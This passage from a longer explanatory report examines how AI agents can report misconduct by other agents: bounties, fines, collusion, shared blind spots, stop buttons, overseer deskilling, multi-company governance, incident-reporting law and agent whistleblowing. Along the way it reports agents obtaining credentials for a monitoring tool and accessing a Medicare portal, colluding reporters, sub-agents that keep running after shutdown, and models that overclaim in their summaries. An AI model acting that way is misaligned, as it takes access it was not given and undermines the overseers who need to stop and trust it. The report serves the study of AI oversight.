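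An agent could also wait for misconduct to become serious before it reports. Liu and colleagues would give no bounty once the damage has happened. This removes the reason to wait, but an agent that discovers the damage late also gets nothing for reporting it, even though the engineer may still need to warn customers. Idowu and colleagues suggest smaller rewards for later reports, which would keep some incentive to come forward, but they did not test this in an experiment.

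Two agents might take turns misbehaving and reporting each other. If the shop pays £100 for each report and fines the offender £40, the pair makes £60 each time. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the bounty comes entirely out of the offender's deposit, so the pair would only move money between themselves. This removes the profit in theory, but an agent could still provoke a third agent into misconduct and collect that agent's deposit.

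Fines for silence can also produce too many reports. In one experiment, Casheekar and Tangirala made the agents less likely to stay silent at the start and quadrupled the audit budget. Unsafe tasks almost disappeared, but in all 96 runs with four witnesses per task and the best-placed audits, the agents stopped nearly all the legitimate tasks too. One possible explanation is that once every witness reports everything, an agent gains nothing by staying silent, because the others still stop its tasks. The experiment doesn't establish the cause. A company that introduces fines should measure how much legitimate work its agents stop, as well as how much misconduct they report.

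### What if the reporters collude or miss the same things?

A reporting agent might strike a deal with the agents it watches. Liu and colleagues consider colluders that make every member put down a deposit, which it loses if it reports. To keep the others from knowing whose deposit to take, they propose hiding the reporter's identity with a cryptographic signature that shows only that someone in a group signed the message. This gives little protection if only two agents knew about the plan, because the one that didn't report can work out who did.

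An auditor can also plan for collusion from the start. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor who expects agents to settle on the stable set of strategies that is worst for the auditor, and who can change the audits after seeing the pattern of reports. The model is theoretical and its agents report on themselves, so it doesn't show that the method would stop language models from protecting one another.

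Reporters that share a blind spot can all miss a problem without colluding. If the dedicated reporter in the shop is a copy of the model that runs the sub-agents, it may also see nothing wrong with using the password, and a larger bounty won't help it notice. Asking more agents to vote can make this worse. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes that a group of AI systems confirm or reject each report, with rewards for those that agree with the consensus and penalties for the rest. If four copies miss a problem and a fifth agent with a different model reports it, the four could reject the report, and the fifth would lose reputation even though it was right.

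Idowu and colleagues recommend using models with different designs, training and developers, and replacing them from time to time. This may reduce shared blind spots, but they haven't tested it with reporting agents. The shop could plant harmless examples of misconduct, as in its test of the sub-agents, and count how many the reporter catches. Even a reporter that caught all 20 examples could be missing nearly 14% of similar cases, and it could be missing every case of a kind that nobody had thought to plant.

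## Who must receive the report, and what must they be able to do?

Suppose the reporting agent in the shop notices that a sub-agent has used the customer password and sends the engineer an accurate report within a minute. The customers are no safer until someone stops the sub-agent and changes the password. That person must understand the report, have time to act on it, and have both the authority to stop the agents and a way of stopping them that works.

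### What a recipient needs

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, summarise a week-long seminar in 2025 at which experts in computing, psychology, philosophy and law discussed when human oversight is effective. They concluded that it depends on four things:

- epistemic access, or being able to find out and understand what matters about the situation
- causal power, or being able to change what the system does
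- self-control, which tiredness or overload might weaken
- fitting intentions, or actually wanting to reduce the risk

The list comes from discussion, not an experiment, but it is useful for checking a job description. An engineer who can read every trace but is not allowed to pause the agents has access without power. An engineer whose bonus depends on finished repairs may have both access and power and still hesitate to stop a productive agent.

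Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, arrive at a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They argue that people can intervene in time only if they know enough about the system, can observe what it does and can control it. Developers of the systems they observed had mostly provided ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

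One of their cases shows why knowledge matters. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The scientists found the mistake only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer, and they recognised it because they knew how the analysis should be done. A duty engineer without that training could have read the same record and missed the mistake.

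The study covers a few cases in one laboratory, so it can't show how often such errors occur, but it does illustrate how much time a proper check takes. Passi and Singh cite a run in which Microsoft's Magentic-One answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Its five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If each of the shop's 24 agents produced that much, the engineer would need more than 11 hours to read it all.

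Authority is easier to provide, but a company has to grant it before an incident. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, cancel its credentials, inspect its traces, demand a rerun and challenge its output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, adds the power to undo an agent's pending actions and switch to manual work. It warns that without such powers, reviewers can approve actions but can't meaningfully intervene.

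The stop button also has to stop an orchestrator's sub-agents. Reid and colleagues describe how sub-agents can keep running after someone shuts down their orchestrator. Suppose the engineer stops one of the shop's orchestrators, but its eight sub-agents carry on, each taking one action a minute. They would take 480 more actions in the next hour, with no orchestrator to receive their reports. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an orchestrator automatically shut down its sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit in case this fails. With a 30-minute limit, the eight could take at most 240 more actions.

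The agents must not be able to interfere with the button either. The ExploitGym agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, and a stop control that relies on similar credentials might fail when the company most needs it.

Stopping is not always safe, however. One group at the seminar considered a person who remotely oversees a fleet of self-driving cars. The cars call for help but make split-second decisions themselves. The group asked whether each car has a safe state, and whether the overseer can always put it there. A car can perhaps pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them missing from both the old location and the new one. The shop's designers would have to define a safe stop for each kind of job in advance. The group also suggested that a request for help should include the reason and a few possible responses, so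 that the overseer doesn't have to work them out.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Even a well-placed overseer may become less capable over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who let agents do the work get less practice at it and so become worse at spotting the agents' mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The operator has to take over in the rare cases that the machine can't handle, but has lost the skill and situational awareness needed to do so.

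Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, of doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before they had used the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no randomised comparison group, so other changes, such as in patients or workload, may explain part of the fall. The doctors were also looking at images, not supervising a team of agents.

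The other evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that they would be worse at checking someone else's essay. In a study closer to agent oversight, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But developers may take these shortcuts to save time, without having lost any skill. Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and no study they cite follows overseers of agents for long enough to measure a decline in skill.

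Careless oversight could also make the agents worse, as can graders who see only final reports. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a developer trains a model on tired users' approvals, the model learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that give the next users even less reason to look closely. This is a prediction, but it fits the overclaiming that Smyth and colleagues found. A company could test it by checking whether approved reports become less accurate from one model version to the next.

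Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to overseeing agents as they did to search engines. They argue convincingly that a person who searches the web judges the results before acting on them, while a person who oversees an agent has to follow a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. This is harder to assess, because agents may also make fewer mistakes as they improve. But Passi and Singh point out that reliable agents can be harder to oversee, since people stop expecting anything to go wrong.

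Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Overseers regularly do some of the work without AI.
- They record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- They take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- The company plants known errors in the agents' work and checks whether overseers catch them, as airports do with fake threats in X-ray images of luggage.
- Nobody oversees work from which they benefit.

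Most of these have some support from other fields, but nobody has shown that they preserve the skills of people who oversee agents. Planted errors and records of how long each person spends on a review are a form of workplace surveillance, and employees may learn to score well on them without paying more attention.

The shop's engineers may most need to practice handling emergencies. If the shop has one serious incident a year and four engineers take turns on duty, each will handle one about every four years. A few drills a year, in which an engineer stops the agents and changes a password on a copy of the system, would take little time. They would also show whether the stop button works.

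### From the engineer to the regulator

The engineer can deal with the immediate danger, but other people have to deal with the rest, and each can do something the person before them can't.

| Recipient | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | Stop the agents and block the password |
| Incident lead | Bring in other teams, compare the report with earlier alerts and keep the evidence |
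| Executive | Keep the system off even if this costs money, and approve a public statement |
| Affected outsider | Protect their own systems or accounts, and ask for the relevant records |
| Regulator | Demand evidence and warn other organisations |

A report can fail at any of these steps even if the person at the previous step did everything right. For example, OpenAI's June responders knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders who handled the July break-in missed its importance. An incident lead who had the record of both alerts and the authority to keep the test closed might have connected the two alerts.

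Affected outsiders are the easiest recipients to forget, because no agent or employee reports to them. They are also often the only people who can limit the harm. If one of the shop's agents has copied a customer's password, only the customer can change it on other websites where they also use it.

A case in Australia shows how long the last steps can take. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days after the access.

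The delay had two parts. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out, depending on when in August it did, and better monitoring might have shortened this part. The government found out another 10 to 40 days later. No improvement in the agents' reports could have shortened this second part, because people at OpenAI already had the information and could have called the government.

A company may have good reason to wait until it has confirmed that its agents were responsible and found out what they saw, since a false alarm could frighten people. But an outsider can use an incomplete report. A government that knows only the date and the name of the portal can save its access logs, close the route and look for other visits. Evidence may also disappear while the company waits. If the operator of a system kept its logs for 30 days, as Claude Code does with transcripts by default, the records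 from 18 June would have been deleted by late July.

The shop could prevent such a delay by setting a deadline as soon as anyone suspects that an outsider is affected. The incident lead would have, say, 24 hours to investigate, and would then have to send the outsider a first report unless an executive gave a written reason not to. Under most arrangements, by contrast, the outsider is told nothing if nobody makes a decision.

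### When the agents belong to different organisations

In the examples so far, one company has controlled all the agents. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent now orders stock from a supplier's sales agent, and the two agree on a delivery that neither company wanted. The shop can stop its own agent and read its trace, but it can't do either with the supplier's.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the minimum set of rules that all the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, for example to trade in the same marketplace. In an open environment, agents deal with strangers and no authority covers them all. A company may move from one situation to another without noticing. For example, if customers start sending their own agents to a shop's help desk, a system that the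 shop thought it controlled now includes agents it can't stop.

Reid and colleagues start from the principle that every agent should have a named human owner who is accountable for it. This fails in ordinary ways, such as when several agents share one account and the log shows only the account's name. It also fails between companies if each has a complete log of its own agents but nobody can match the two logs. They recommend shared identities for agents, logs that reveal any tampering, and records that each company signs. A signature doesn't prove that a record is true, but the company can't later deny having made it.

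Even complete records may not show who was at fault if the agents' steps were harmful only in combination. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that the organisations assign responsibility by role in advance. They also want the members of a shared system to report incidents to one another and agree beforehand how to respond to a data leak.

One of their examples shows how the duties are divided between the buyer and the marketplace. A buyer lets its agent spend up to $20,000, then realises during the negotiations that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The mistake is the buyer's, but the buyer can't cancel the deal on its own, because the seller may already be acting on it. The marketplace could have prevented this with a cooling-off period, and the buyer could have made its agent check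 the limit again before agreeing.

A simpler rule would make whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for coherent oversight of the whole chain, including the sub-agents of other organisations. Outsiders would then know whom to call. The rule works well when one orchestrator gives out all the tasks, as in the shop, but less well when the shop's orchestrator hires a supplier's agent that has its own sub-agents. It doesn't settle who is responsible in a marketplace where no orchestrator is in charge.

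The rule could also give a company a duty it has no power to carry out. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure they could not have prevented, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A small company that runs the orchestrator for several large ones could be blamed in the same way.

The two approaches can work together. The orchestrator's operator could receive all the reports and contact everyone affected, while each organisation remained responsible for stopping its own agents and handing over their traces. The contract would have to specify these duties before the agents started work. Nobody has tested either approach in a real incident involving several companies, and neither helps much in an open environment, where the other agent's owner may be unknown.

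### What does the law require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to watch for problems, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that the developer decides which oversight measures are appropriate, and either builds them in or leaves them to the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

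These duties are close to what Passi and Singh ask for, but they don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The shop's coding agents would probably not count as high-risk even then.

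Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authorities. The developer normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. Since the Article covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before the postponed dates.

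Critics of the European Commission's guidance on Article 73 object that it assumes each incident involves one system and one event. In the case of the unwanted delivery, each developer could truthfully conclude that its own agent had worked normally, and neither would file a report. When harm builds up over weeks from many small actions, it isn't obvious when the 15 days begin. Guidance can encourage companies to file joint reports, but it can't fully answer the objection, because the Article itself requires a report only when an incident is linked to a particular AI system. The EU would probably have to change the law to cover harm that arises only from interactions between systems.

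Two American states set deadlines for developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a limit of 72 hours.

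The deadlines are short, but California's definition is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Agents reading someone's health records would not by itself meet the definition. If a 72-hour limit had covered the access to the Medicare portal, OpenAI would have had to report it by 3 September, even if it found out only on 31 August.

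Neither state's law would apply to the shop, because it only uses models. If the shop is in the UK, its main duty comes from data protection law. It has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. So the engineer's question about whether the tests reached customer records has a legal deadline.

### May an agent report to outsiders?

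All of these rules leave it to humans to tell the authorities. If the executives do nothing, an agent with access to email could report to the regulator directly.

In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should be able to report a company's wrongdoing to outsiders under strict rules. Companies know far more about their products than users do, and an agent inside the company may see wrongdoing that no outsider could discover. One of their examples is the software that asks website visitors for consent to collect their data. Researchers have found that some sites collect the data even when visitors refuse. An agent that noticed this could first tell the company, then an auditor, and finally the users and the regulator.

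They set out the rules formally. A report counts as protected whistleblowing only if the agent had privileged access to the information, alleges serious wrongdoing by the company that made or deployed it, and uses an authorised channel. The evidence must not contradict the claim. The channels have three levels, where 0 is the company's own compliance team, 1 is an independent auditor and 2 is a regulator. The agent has followed the procedure if

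level = 0, or the case is urgent and level = 1 or 2

The system then replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, and only designated investigators can look up who it was.

Slavkovik and colleagues write that a report may also go higher when level 0 fails, but the formula has no term for this. If the compliance team ignored an agent's report of a non-urgent case and the agent then wrote to the auditor, the formula would class the second report as an unauthorised disclosure. The rule could instead allow a report to level 1 once level 0 has had a fixed time to respond. The definition also covers only wrongdoing by the company, so it would not protect an agent that told a regulator about another agent's break-in.

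One strong argument for keeping agents' reports inside the company is that most of them could be false, even if agents rarely make mistakes. Suppose agents do a million jobs, of which 100 involve serious wrongdoing. If they recognise 90% of those cases and mistakenly suspect wrongdoing in 0.1% of the other jobs, they send 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. A compliance team could sort through these privately, but a regulator that received them all would open about 11 false cases for every real one, and the accused might not know who had reported them or why.

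Privacy is another concern. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart house that detects cannabis smoke in a teenager's room and could call the police. They favour very strong protection for what happens in people's homes, and treat reports about users as a separate problem from whistleblowing on companies. If people thought an agent might send their documents to the authorities, many, including honest people who feared a misunderstanding, would stop giving it anything sensitive. An attacker could also plant fake evidence of fraud to make the agent send confidential files to an address that appears to belong to a regulator.

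AI developers have so far favoured internal channels. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle. But it instructs Claude to rule this out for now unless authorised, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm and society has no arrangements for such reports. Under the constitution, Claude should still tell the humans it works for about dangerous behaviour by other AI systems, even if they haven't asked. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from making themselves enforcers of the law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

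These policies are reasonable while false reports are likely, but they depend on someone inside the company reading the reports and acting on them. The DeepMind agents used an internal channel that nobody was monitoring. An internal channel is also weakest when the company itself is responsible for the misconduct, since the people who receive the report may be the people accused in it.

Human employees can fill part of this gap. EU law requires organisations to provide channels for staff to report breaches of certain laws, and protects those staff from retaliation, including when they go to an outside authority. An engineer who receives an agent's report and sees executives suppress it can judge whether it is true and take it further. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether this protection covers a developer who builds a system that reports automatically, and unclear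 who would be liable if such a system made a false accusation.

A company can also authorise an outside recipient in advance. The shop could send a copy of every serious report to an independent auditor who has promised to keep customers' data confidential. The agent would not have to decide whether to break a confidence, and the head of technology could no longer suppress a report by ignoring it. To act on a report, the auditor would need the right to read the traces and to contact the regulator.
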